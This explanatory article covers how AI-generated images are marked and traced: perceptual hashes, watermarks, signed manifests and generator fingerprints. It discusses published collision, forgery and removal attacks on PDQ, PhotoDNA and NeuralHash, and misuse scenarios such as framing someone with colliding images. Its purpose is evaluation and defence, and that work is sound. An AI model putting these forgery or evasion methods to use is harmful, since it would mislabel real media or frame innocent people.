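# Fingerprints of AI-generated content: surviving edits and resisting forgery

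## How content is marked, and the two ways a mark can fail

Marks on digital content show where an image, recording, video or text came from. Some have been used for decades. Stock-photo agencies lay a translucent logo over their previews, broadcasters embed ownership data in their signals, and online platforms compare uploads with lists of known illegal images. Since the arrival of generative AI, marks have also been used to distinguish machine-made content from camera or microphone recordings, and lawmakers have begun to require them. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer generative AI have had to mark its output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, although those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to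 meeting this requirement. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have both assessed it as adequate.

According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for metadata, the code calls for companies to combine two marks, a digitally signed record attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content. A register of fingerprints or logs is optional. IPTC also says that the Act's aim is for marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and that no existing technique has all four qualities.

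A mark is useful only if it survives ordinary changes to a file, such as compression by a messaging app or a crop to fit a page, and if nobody can make it appear on content it does not belong to. These requirements are in tension because a check that tolerates changes to the content also makes forgery easier.

### One picture, three marks

Suppose a company's image generator produces a picture of a flooded street, and the company wants to recognise that picture wherever it turns up. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares three techniques the company could use: fingerprints, watermarks and signed provenance records (manifests).

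To take a *fingerprint* of the picture, the company computes a short identifier from it with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length and always gives the same string for the same file. The company stores the identifier in a database and leaves the picture unchanged. When a copy appears, the company hashes the copy and looks up the result.

Two very different kinds of function are called hashes. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file into a string, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Two equal cryptographic hashes therefore mean, for practical purposes, that the files are identical, but they can't match a picture to a copy that a website has recompressed. A *perceptual hash* gives pictures that look alike the same or nearly the same string.

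*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The picture is turned grey, shrunk and divided into a 5 × 5 grid, and the brightness within each square is averaged. Each square then gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average of all 25 and a 0 if it is darker. Ofcom's sample picture comes out as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Saving the flooded street as a smaller JPEG would shift each square's average slightly, and a bit would flip only where a square was already close to the overall average. PDQ, a function that Facebook open-sourced in 2019, applies the same principle in finer detail. It breaks a shrunken copy of the picture into 256 wave patterns of light and dark and records one bit for each, according to whether the pattern's strength is above the median.

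NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, defines a *watermark* as information embedded in the content itself, in the pixels or the words, rather than in a separate channel such as a metadata field. The company might adjust pixel values in a pattern too faint to see, or have the generator start from random noise that already contains a pattern, in which case no unmarked original ever exists. A matching detector later searches a copy for the pattern. With some watermarks, the detector can tell only whether the mark is present, while others carry an identification number that the company can use to look up its record of the flooded street. Detection is statistical, so a detector will miss some marked pictures and flag some unmarked ones.

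A *manifest* is a record that accompanies the picture and lists who made the file, with what tool, and what edits followed. The company adds a *digital signature*, which it computes from the record with a secret key. It publishes a matching key that anybody can use to check that the signature belongs to the record. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, and any change to the record invalidates the existing one. The record also contains a cryptographic hash of the picture, which ties it to that exact file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the leading standard, calls this a hard binding, unlike the soft binding that a watermark or fingerprint provides. Young and colleagues stress that a valid signature proves who signed the record and that nothing has changed since, but the signer can still sign a false record. The record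 is also easy to lose. A screenshot of the flooded street has none, and some social media sites remove it on upload.

Researchers also use "fingerprint" for the faint statistical regularities that generators leave in their output without anyone deliberately adding them. Such a *model fingerprint* points to the generator rather than to a particular picture, so using it doesn't require a database of past output. NIST treats the search for such characteristics as a branch of detection, separate from tracking provenance data.

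### Distance and threshold

Comparing two perceptual hashes is a matter of counting. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so 01000 and 01010 lie at distance 1. A check then needs a *threshold*, the largest distance that it still accepts as a match. Write $H$ for the hash function, $d$ for the Hamming distance, $D$ for the database and $t$ for the threshold. A picture $x$ matches if

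$$d(H(x), h) \le t \quad \text{for at least one } h \text{ in } D.$$

PDQ's designers suggest a threshold of 30 out of 256 bits. Watermark detectors also have a threshold, usually a minimum score.

### Misses, false matches and forgeries

A check can miss content it should recognise or accept content it should reject. Either error can happen by accident or be caused deliberately.

Accidental misses come from benign edits, the changes people make with no thought of any mark. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tried PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations with the threshold at 30. Changing the file format did almost no harm, and 99.96% of the converted images still matched. Cropping was another matter. Cutting away less than 5% of an image carried its hash past the threshold, and at about 20% the cropped copy lay nearly as far from its original as a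 random picture would. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured a wider set of edits on 250,000 photographs from Flickr. Converted into bits out of PDQ's 256, the average distances between a photograph and its edited copy look like this:

| Edit | Average distance (bits) |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 30% quality | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
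| 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Small logo in the corner | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from each side | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |
| An unrelated photograph | 128 |

A threshold of 30 easily matches copies that have been compressed or resized, but hardly ever matches copies that have been cropped or given a border. Results for an added logo are mixed, because the distances spread by about 13 bits around their average and many copies end up above the threshold. Anyone would recognize a mirrored photograph as the same picture, yet its PDQ hash is as far from the original's as the hash of an unrelated photograph.

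Dalins and colleagues argue that cropping and rotation should count as adversarial, meaning that people do them to defeat detection. That may be true of the material police deal with, but it is less true of everyday pictures, which people crop all the time.

*Removal* is deliberately changing content so that its mark is no longer detected. Cropping an image to fit a magazine column and cropping it to remove a mark may change the pixels in the same way, but someone trying to remove the mark will choose an edit that the detector handles badly. NIST therefore distinguishes a watermark's robustness, meaning that it stays detectable after innocuous changes such as compression, filtering or cropping, from its security, meaning that it withstands attempts to remove it, tamper with it or insert a forged one. California's AI Transparency Act calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily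 difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, but Young and colleagues think present techniques cannot make disclosures that hard to remove.

A false match can be a *collision*, in which two different items have the same hash, or a near-collision, in which their hashes differ but fall within the matching threshold. Ofcom illustrates accidental false matches with photographs of hamburgers. Two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not, because the function compares images without identifying what they depict.

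*Forgery*, which some researchers call spoofing, means making a mark verify on content it does not belong to. Young and colleagues describe several motives for it: to attribute a work to someone who did not make it, to pass off synthetic media as authentic, or to make authentic media look synthetic. For example, someone could put a generator's mark on a real photograph of a flood, and an official who wants to deny the flood could then dismiss the photograph as AI-made.

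A forgery can be gross or subtle. In a gross forgery, content unrelated to anything the company made, such as a stranger's holiday photo, passes the check as the company's output. In a subtle one, the forger changes a small part of a genuine marked picture, perhaps a face in the crowd or the date on a street sign, and the check accepts the result because so little has changed. Young and colleagues point out that a minor edit can change the meaning of content without changing its fingerprint. In the toy hash, any edit that leaves each of the 25 squares on the same side of the average leaves the hash unchanged, even if it changes what the picture means.

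For a mark that tolerates edits, then, *unforgeability* can only mean that content far from anything its claimed source produced will not verify. It gives no protection against a small edit with a large effect, because the mark is designed to tolerate small edits. A manifest bound to the content by a cryptographic hash does detect the altered street sign, but it also fails after every harmless recompression.

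### How rare a chance match is

If each bit of a 256-bit hash were an independent coin flip, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 1/4) = 8. With a match threshold of 32 bits, an unrelated picture would match only if its distance were at least (128 − 32)/8 = 12 standard deviations below the average, which has a binomial probability of about 6 × 10⁻³⁷. Checking a billion pictures against a billion stored hashes takes 10¹⁸ comparisons, and the chance of even one accidental match among them would be less than one in 10¹⁸.

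Typical pairs of real photographs fit the coin-flip model closely. McKeown and Buchanan compared some 50 million random pairs and found an average PDQ distance of 128 bits with a standard deviation of 8.2. But their closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which coin flips would produce less than once in 10⁵⁹ comparisons. They had removed only exact duplicate files from the collection, so that pair may well be two shots of one scene. A real database will also contain multiple shots of the same scene, which the coin-flip model does not account for.

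The bits of a PDQ hash are not independent. Each bit records a comparison with the median, so half of them are 1 for any picture with enough detail. Two hashes with equally many 1s always differ in an even number of places, which is why Dalins and colleagues found no converted image at distance 1 from its original. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, found that when the hash is arranged as a square, mirroring a picture affects only alternate rows or columns. A plain count of differing bits ignores such patterns. A distance measure that took them into account solved the problem of mirrored copies completely, without changing the hash.

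The large safety margin also shrinks quickly when the threshold is raised to catch more edits. Cropping 5% from each side of a picture changes its PDQ hash by 83 bits on average, so catching roughly half of such copies takes a threshold of about 83. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of software that checks pictures on people's own devices, used almost exactly this threshold, accepting distances up to 0.325 of the bits, and 1% of harmless images matched. Chance alone could produce that rate. If hash bits were coin flips, a random pair would fall within 83 bits about once in a hundred million comparisons, so a picture checked against a million stored hashes would have a 1% chance of a false match. McKeown gives the general rule that where the distances of true copies overlap with those of unrelated pictures, any threshold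 trades false matches against misses.

A forger can search deliberately for images with the same hash instead of trying pictures at random. Such collisions must exist, because a 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, while a one-megapixel colour image has 2 to the power of 24 million possible versions, so on average an immense number of images share each value. Collisions must exist for cryptographic hashes too, but there a forger cannot tell whether the search is getting closer to one. A perceptual hash has to change gradually as the picture changes, or it would not survive compression, and a forger can use that gradual change to guide the search. Researchers have constructed collisions for NeuralHash, a function that Apple developed to detect known images of child sexual abuse.

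A low rate of chance matches therefore shows little about how easily a mark can be forged. Assessing a mark means asking which edits it survives, who can forge it, and what secret or assumption it depends on. A manifest depends on the signing key staying secret and on someone properly maintaining the list of trusted signers. Many watermarks depend on a secret key or algorithm, which makes public checking difficult; NIST warns that releasing the key could let anyone apply the mark. A perceptual hash such as PDQ has no key, and anyone can download the function and compute it. Microsoft licenses its perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, under restrictions, and the protection this gives depends on how well the details stay hidden.

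## Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA: collisions in deployed perceptual hashes

NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ are perceptual hashes that Apple, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) built to find copies of known illegal pictures, chiefly child sexual abuse material. A company that wants to recognise its generator's pictures by fingerprint faces much the same problem. Researchers have spent years trying to break these three functions, so their results are a good guide to how far a fingerprint match can be trusted.

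### From picture to hash

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described how it turns a picture into 96 bits. The software first resizes the picture to 360 × 360 pixels, then a neural network with 1.8 million parameters reduces the pixels to 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give nearly the same numbers to a picture and to a scaled or cropped version of it, and clearly different numbers to unrelated pictures. The 128 numbers define an arrow in 128-dimensional space, and the arrows for similar pictures point in similar directions.

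In the last step, 96 fixed planes cut through this space, and each supplies one bit: 1 if the arrow lies on one side of the plane, 0 if it lies on the other. With $z(x)$ for the arrow of picture $x$, and $b_i$ for the numbers that fix the tilt of plane $i$,

$$h_i(x) = 1 \text{ if } b_i \cdot z(x) \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Recompressing a picture turns its arrow a little, and a bit flips only if the arrow crosses that bit's plane. If the planes are random, the chance that a given plane separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180°. Two pictures whose arrows are 2° apart would differ in about one of the 96 bits, and two whose arrows are 90° apart would differ in about 48.

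PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, uses no machine learning. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) summarises what outsiders had worked out. The software shrinks the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 patches, which overlap so that slight cropping changes the hash less. In each patch it measures how strongly the brightness changes towards the left, right, top and bottom. That gives a hash of 144 one-byte numbers, or 1,152 bits. Researchers compare two hashes either by adding up the 144 absolute differences (the L1 distance) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 distance). Microsoft has disclosed neither the distance it uses nor its threshold for a match.

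PDQ, with its 256 wave patterns, does without machine learning too.

| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2021 | 2009 | 2019 |
| Hash | 96 bits | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) | 256 bits |
| Computed from | 128 learned features | Edges in 36 patches | 256 wave patterns |
| Design | Extracted from devices in 2021 | Secret, but outsiders described it in 2026 | Published |

All three hashes are designed to survive compression and resizing, but cropping is harder for them. PDQ usually fails to match a picture after even a slight crop, and *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* lists cropping and rotation among PhotoDNA's weaknesses. Struppek and colleagues found that standard image transformations can also change a NeuralHash.

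Prokos and colleagues report the opposite pattern. In their test on 157 photographs and edited copies, PDQ recognised nearly all the crops, even with 70% or 80% of the picture removed, while PDQ and PhotoDNA each found only 34% to 54% of the compressed copies. If PDQ could recognise a fifth of a picture but often missed mildly compressed copies, that would contradict every other measurement of it. The labels for cropping and compression were probably swapped, which would explain the discrepancy.

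### August 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photographs on people's devices as they uploaded them to iCloud. The device would compare each photograph's hash with an encrypted list from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-protection organisations. Apple would learn nothing from a single match. The scheme used threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces and requires a certain number of them to reconstruct it, so Apple could open the matching photographs only after an account had produced enough matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at "less than one in one trillion per year".

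NeuralHash was already present in Apple's operating systems. A developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it and published a tool for running it on other computers. Within hours, Cory Cornelius had constructed two different images with the same hash. Soon afterwards, Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow ran the function over ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.4 million photographs, and found two pairs of different, unaltered pictures that collided.

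Struppek and colleagues then measured how reliably an attacker could force a collision. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the list of illegal pictures, tried to alter 10,000 ImageNet photographs so that each would match an entry, and succeeded with 90.8%. Many of the altered photographs had patches of colour, some conspicuous and others hard to notice. The researchers had full access to the neural network, as anyone did after Ygvar's release.

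They also described how people might misuse such collisions. Someone could send innocent-looking pictures to a person to get that person reported, or spread enough of them to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. A government could alter pictures popular with its critics so that they match the list, and then see whose devices held them.

Apple had prepared for forged matches. Its engineers said that nothing would happen until there were about 30 matches. Apple's servers would then check the matching pictures against the list again, using a second, independent hash that Apple kept secret. Apple said this check was meant to reject pictures that had been altered to fool NeuralHash, in a description quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork. A human reviewer would then look at low-resolution copies. Eric Rescorla, the security engineer who writes the blog, answered the title question of his post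 *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* with "Not much", and thought that these layers mattered more than the hash.

Rescorla was right that a hash collision did not break the whole system. But most of the public criticism concerned the precedent of scanning people's own devices, which no better hash could fix. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, and the company replaced it with a new version around the end of 2023 without saying what it is for.

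### Why faces collide

Collisions between unaltered pictures follow from arithmetic. Take 23 people, who make 253 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so it is more likely than not that some pair does. In the same way, $N$ pictures make about $N^2/2$ pairs. If a hash has $B$ equally likely values, the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{N^2}{2B},$$

which reaches one when $N$ is about $\sqrt{2B}$. Cryptographers call this rough limit, the square root of the number of possible values, the *birthday bound*. For a 96-bit hash it is $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion pictures.

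The bound holds only if the pictures spread evenly over all the values. Portraits do not. They share a layout, with an oval in the middle, two dark spots and a mouth, so their arrows in NeuralHash's space point in similar directions and many of the 96 planes have nearly every portrait on the same side. A bit that is almost always 1 does little to tell two portraits apart. If bit $i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, and the bits are independent, two hashes are equal with probability

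$$\prod_{i=1}^{96}\left(p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right).$$

An evenly split bit contributes a factor of 0.5 to this product. A bit that is 1 in 80% of pictures contributes 0.68, so it counts as only 0.56 of a bit. Correlated bits lower the total further, since two bits that always agree count as one.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often different pictures have the same hash when nobody has altered them to force a match. Their method required no knowledge of how the function works. They hashed 202,599 pictures without people and the same number of celebrity portraits. They also hashed four blurred versions of each portrait, because people who share abuse material often blur faces. Whenever two hashes were equal, they checked by eye whether the pictures were different, and did not count doubtful cases as collisions.

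| Pictures | Expected hashes before first collision, from bias alone | Observed | Colliding sets of different pictures | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | $2^{47.8}$ | none found | 0 | – |
| Portraits | $2^{43.5}$ | $2^{16.1}$ | 12 | 64.7% |
| Portraits, light blur | $2^{41.1}$ | $2^{15.2}$ | 12 | 65.9% |
| Portraits, only the face blurred | $2^{38.9}$ | $2^{16.1}$ | 6 | 77.3% |
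| Portraits, medium blur | $2^{37.5}$ | $2^{12.6}$ | 126 | 57.9% |
| Portraits, heavy blur | $2^{34.1}$ | $2^{11.6}$ | 270 | 47.3% |

The first collision among ordinary portraits came after about 70,000 hashes instead of 280 trillion ($2^{48}$). Biased bits explain only a small part of that drop, lowering the number to $2^{43.5}$. Most of the drop must come from bits that depend on each other. Among the portraits, 14% of pairs of bits agreed noticeably more or less often than half the time, compared with 0.2% among pictures without people.

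The last column counts missed matches. At least 4,629 of the portraits were duplicates or near-duplicates of others and should have shared a hash with them, but NeuralHash failed to match about two thirds of these. The researchers counted only equal hashes as matches, whereas Apple's documents indicate that the planned system would also have accepted close ones, which would reduce the misses but add false matches. Heavy blur has a similar effect because it makes all portraits more alike. It lowers the share of missed matches to 47% and raises collisions from 12 to 270.

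Twelve collisions among some 20 billion pairs of portraits is a rate of about one in 1.6 billion. An ideal 31-bit hash would collide about as often, so roughly 65 of NeuralHash's 96 bits are wasted on portraits. Dwyer found two collisions among about a trillion pairs of pictures in ImageNet, which includes animals, tools, vehicles and much else. Pairs of portraits therefore collide some 300 times as often as pairs of ImageNet pictures.

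PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, twelve times as many as NeuralHash's, but PhotoDNA also matches hashes that are close rather than identical, which makes false matches more likely. Earlier research had recommended an L2 threshold between 150 and 175 and had found no false matches below a distance of 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144. At a threshold of 150, there was one false match among the portraits, after about $2^{17}$ hashes, and PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the near-duplicates. At 175, there were 32 false matches, the first after $2^{14.6}$ (about 25,000) hashes, and PhotoDNA missed 17.8% of the near-duplicates. For portraits, PhotoDNA resisted collisions about as well as an ideal 34-bit hash at a threshold of 150, an estimate that rests on a single collision, and about as well as an ideal 29-bit hash at 175.

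These rates depend on whether one counts pairs of hashes or pictures. Farid and Microsoft have put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at one in 50 billion, and the European Commission has repeated the figure, but nobody has published how they arrived at it. If it is a rate per pair of hashes, it is close to the rate of one false match in 20 billion pairs at threshold 150, although the rate at threshold 175 is some 80 times higher. If it is a rate per picture, it is too low by many orders of magnitude, because a service compares each picture with an entire list. The 2008 requirements for the technology are worded in terms of misclassifying an image, which supports the second reading, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also read it that way. The rate per picture also grows with the size of the collection, and they estimate that in a set of 100 million portraits, 5.5% would share a NeuralHash with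 a different picture and 16.1% would have a PhotoDNA false match at threshold 175.

Celebrity portraits are an unusually narrow test because most face the camera and more than 70% show white people. When the researchers submitted the paper, nobody with access to real abuse material had agreed to repeat the experiment, so the collision rates that matter most to police remain unknown. Apple did reproduce every NeuralHash result, and the researchers state that the PhotoDNA figures hold for the version now in use. Apple's newer NeuralHash did no better overall than PhotoDNA, with the same 12 collisions on plain portraits and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones.

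### How hard is a forged match?

A forger can create collisions deliberately. Prokos and colleagues took 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to alter the first of each pair until its hash matched the second's. They computed hashes with a leaked copy of the PhotoDNA program and Facebook's code for PDQ, but treated both functions as black boxes. They reached their baseline on 17 of the 30 pairs for PhotoDNA and on all 30 for PDQ, in three to four hours. With better settings, the figure for PhotoDNA rose to 27.

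The researchers' baselines were an L1 distance of 1,800 for PhotoDNA and 90 differing bits for PDQ, just below the smallest distances they had found between any two of 157 different photographs. The PDQ baseline is generous, because the designers' threshold of 30 bits would have rejected one of the paper's own examples, which had a distance of 88. The researchers later produced identical PDQ hashes for all 30 pairs, but those pictures had heavy visible noise. The PhotoDNA pictures were only slightly damaged, even at a distance of 342.

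Until March 2026, the best source on PhotoDNA was the leaked program. That month, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The description shows that small changes to a picture have predictable effects on the hash, which makes collisions much easier to find. Earlier work had reached only near-collisions, but the researchers produced exact ones within seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. They could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, which the designer had said was impossible. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the deployed version.

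Removal, which means changing a known picture until its hash no longer matches, is generally easier than forgery. Researchers are still working to harden hashes against it, as in *Double Down on Defense* (2026).

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, judged NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ much more favourably. They argued that earlier attacks had succeeded only because they ignored the limits a real attacker faces. In their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs, the attacker could submit pictures and see their hashes but knew nothing else about the function. The attacker had about 5,000 attempts per picture, could change the picture only slightly, and had to bring its hash within 10% of the target. No forgery succeeded against any of the three functions. They attribute this partly to hash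 bits flipping irregularly when a picture changes slightly, which makes it hard to tell whether an attempt has come closer to the target.

Madden and colleagues' requirement for how closely the hashes must match is fair. It allows a difference of 10% of PDQ's bits, or about 26, which is near the designers' threshold, while the baseline of Prokos and colleagues allows 35%. The limit on visible change is reasonable when someone will look at the picture. By Madden and colleagues' measure, Prokos and colleagues had changed their pictures two to four times as much as this limit allows. But a forger who only needs to pass an automated check may not care about some noise.

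The limit on attempts is much harder to defend. It makes sense when the function runs on someone else's server, which can count queries and cut off a user who sends too many. Prokos and colleagues computed roughly two million hashes per picture for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ, more than any careful service would answer. But copies of all three programs exist, and anyone who has one can compute as many hashes as they like. Madden and colleagues say they could process only a small number of pictures and queries partly because their software was slow.

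Madden and colleagues' remaining assumption is that the attacker cannot see inside the function. They justified it on the grounds that PhotoDNA is proprietary and that Apple had replaced the NeuralHash that Ygvar extracted. But PDQ's design had been public since 2019, and PhotoDNA's has effectively been public since March 2026. Of the three, only the new NeuralHash still fits the assumption, and people can run even that one on a Mac. Their result is therefore evidence about a hash kept on a server that limits queries, but it is little evidence about one that anybody can download. It also doesn't apply to the collisions between unaltered portraits, which involve no attacker. The question remains open even in their black-box setting, since Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) have used language models to develop new attacks of this kind in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box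 Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*.

### Secrecy, thresholds and human review

Unlike some newer cryptographic hashes, none of the three functions has a proof that collisions are hard to find, so the organisations that use them rely on protections outside the hash.

Secrecy protected PhotoDNA for about a decade. Companies had to sign confidentiality agreements to get it, and Microsoft's cloud service restricts customers' access to the algorithm, the database and the results of scans. In 2020, somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software. A function stays secret longer if it never leaves one organisation's servers, so Apple's second hash, which would have stayed on Apple's servers, was the stronger idea. A forger who had produced a NeuralHash collision on their own computer could not have tested the picture against the second hash. Apple never deployed the system, so nobody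 knows how well this would have worked.

Young and colleagues suggest replacing a hash function when outsiders work out how it operates, but they warn that it may be impossible to move an existing database to a new function. A hash cannot be converted into a different kind of hash without the original picture. Making hashes longer is another option, but a longer hash reveals more about the picture.

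Apple's threshold of 30 matches protected well against chance matches. Suppose somebody has 10,000 portraits on a phone, the list contains a million hashes, and portraits match it as often as the celebrity portraits matched each other. Each portrait would have about a 0.06% chance of a false match, so about six would match. If the matches were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be a little under one in a trillion, about what Apple promised, even with a hash this weak. With 20,000 portraits it would be about four in a million. The true chance would be higher because real photographs are not independent; a parent may take fifty nearly identical pictures of one child. The threshold gives little protection against a person who deliberately sends someone dozens of forged pictures.

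Human reviewers can catch forged matches that pass the threshold, because they can see that a picture of a protest march is not the listed material. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, and that such a rate requires a great deal of human checking. A wrongly flagged user may lose access to an account during the review. Prokos and colleagues point out that review also defeats the purpose of encryption on an encrypted messaging service, because the provider sees a private picture that should never have matched. Review cannot catch copies that the hash missed, because reviewers never see them.

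### What carries over to a registry of AI output

Suppose the company with the flooded street keeps a fingerprint of everything its generator makes, and a newsroom asks whether a picture is in the registry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that a false match attaches someone else's provenance to a picture. For example, a real photograph of a flood would be labelled as AI-made.

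The same collision arithmetic applies to the registry, and more entries mean more false matches per lookup. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service with millions of entries needs a false-match rate of $10^{-7}$ per comparison or lower, but it would have to be a good deal lower. At $10^{-7}$, a registry of one million entries produces on average one false match for every ten lookups, and a registry of ten million produces one per lookup. NeuralHash's rate on portraits is much lower, about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, but a registry of a billion portraits would still produce about six false matches for every ten lookups.

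Popular image generators are likely to fill a registry with narrow classes of picture, since many customers ask for headshots, product shots and the same few styles of illustration. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. A collision between two of the company's own pictures is harmless for identifying the generator, though it may lead to the wrong customer. The harmful collisions are between a registered picture and one the generator did not make.

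Other lessons from the illegal-image systems do not apply to AI fingerprints. Apple could wait for 30 matches because it was judging an account, but the newsroom has to judge a single picture. Child-protection organisations choose what goes on their lists, whereas a generator's registry includes any image that customers generate. Nobody is reported to the police over a wrong AI label, but the error may be public, and a forger may have intended it.

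The company has a big advantage over the police because it can lawfully keep the original pictures. It can recompute every fingerprint when it changes to a better function. It can also show a person the stored original beside the queried copy, and that person would notice at once that a forged match joins two unrelated pictures, or that somebody has changed the date on the street sign. Automating this comparison is harder. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a second stage that checks whether details in the two pictures line up geometrically, but it did not recognise more copies at the same rate of false matches.

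A registry can also keep its fingerprint function on its own servers and limit the number of queries. These conditions are close to those under which Madden and colleagues found all three hashes hard to forge. Client-side scanning could not do this, because the function had to run on the user's phone. When the function stays on the servers, outsiders have to send their pictures to the company and trust its answer. If newsrooms and rival platforms are to compute fingerprints themselves, the function has to be public, and then the results on NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA apply in full.

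Fingerprinting methods miss some edited copies even without an attacker. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 35 methods, with registries of up to 98,985 images, and held the image methods to a rate of $10^{-7}$ false matches per comparison. The best recognised 75.5% of the edited copies, but it was trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely use recognised 65.0%. An image with no match in the registry may therefore still have come from the generator.

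## The Edinburgh tests: traces that image generators leave by themselves

A registry can identify only pictures whose maker stored a fingerprint of them. Anyone can download an open image generator and run it at home, and nobody registers the pictures it makes. Forensic researchers can still check such pictures for a model fingerprint, the traces that the generator itself leaves, without the developer's cooperation. Kai Yao and Marc Juarez of the University of Edinburgh tested how easily somebody can erase these traces or imitate another generator's.

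### Where the traces come from

Enlargement leaves a trace. Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and double its size several times until it is as large as the finished picture. A common way to double a row of $N$ values is to put a zero after each value and then smooth the row with a filter. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) works out what this does to the spectrum, which records how strongly waves of each fineness contribute to the picture. Let $x$ be the short row, with spectrum $X$, and let $Y$ be the spectrum of the doubled row. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so

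$$Y(k) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} x(m)\, e^{-2\pi i k (2m)/(2N)} = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} x(m)\, e^{-2\pi i k m/N} = X(k), \quad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1.$$

$X$ repeats after $N$ steps, and $Y$ has $2N$ entries, so the new spectrum contains the old one twice. The extra copy consists of fine waves that don't belong in the picture. The filter should remove them, but in many generators training sets the filter's values, and this doesn't guarantee that the waves will be removed. Any that remain form a faint checkerboard. A filter that removes too much leaves the picture blurry, which also reveals that it was generated.

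*Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) tested two common enlargement techniques by shrinking real pictures to half size and having a simple network restore them. Both heavily distorted the spectrum. A classifier can detect the distortion from a curve that summarises the whole spectrum. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), the paper also proposed a training penalty that pushes a generator's spectrum towards that of real pictures. A developer who only wants better pictures could therefore weaken the trace unintentionally.

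Noise offers another way in. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave a stable pattern on every photograph it takes, and Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for something similar in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones. They ran each picture through a denoising filter and subtracted the result, which left a residue $R_i$. They modelled it as a fixed pattern $F$ plus random noise $W_i$:

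$$R_i = F + W_i.$$

Averaging the residues of 512 pictures shrinks the random part by a factor of about 23 (the square root of 512) and leaves $F$ unchanged. To find the source of a new picture, the method compared its residue with each stored pattern and chose the closest. With 20 GANs and two cameras as candidates, it identified the right source for 90.3% of pictures, and for 90.1% when the generated pictures were lightly JPEG-compressed. The additive model is a simplification, since Klier and Baier (2026) found that the noise in AI-generated images is not mainly additive.

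Researchers can also leave the choice of features to a neural network. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained one on 100,000 pictures from each source. It condenses a picture to 512 numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score for each candidate source. Even two GANs with the same design and training data left distinguishable traces if their training had started from different random values, because training settles on different weights each time. *ManiFPT* (2024) gave a general definition of a generator's fingerprint as the way its pictures deviate from the range of real ones.

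All these methods fit one formula. An extractor $\phi$ turns a picture $x$ into features, and a classifier $h$ picks the likeliest generator from a fixed list:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = h(\phi(x)).$$

### Fourteen methods, twelve generators

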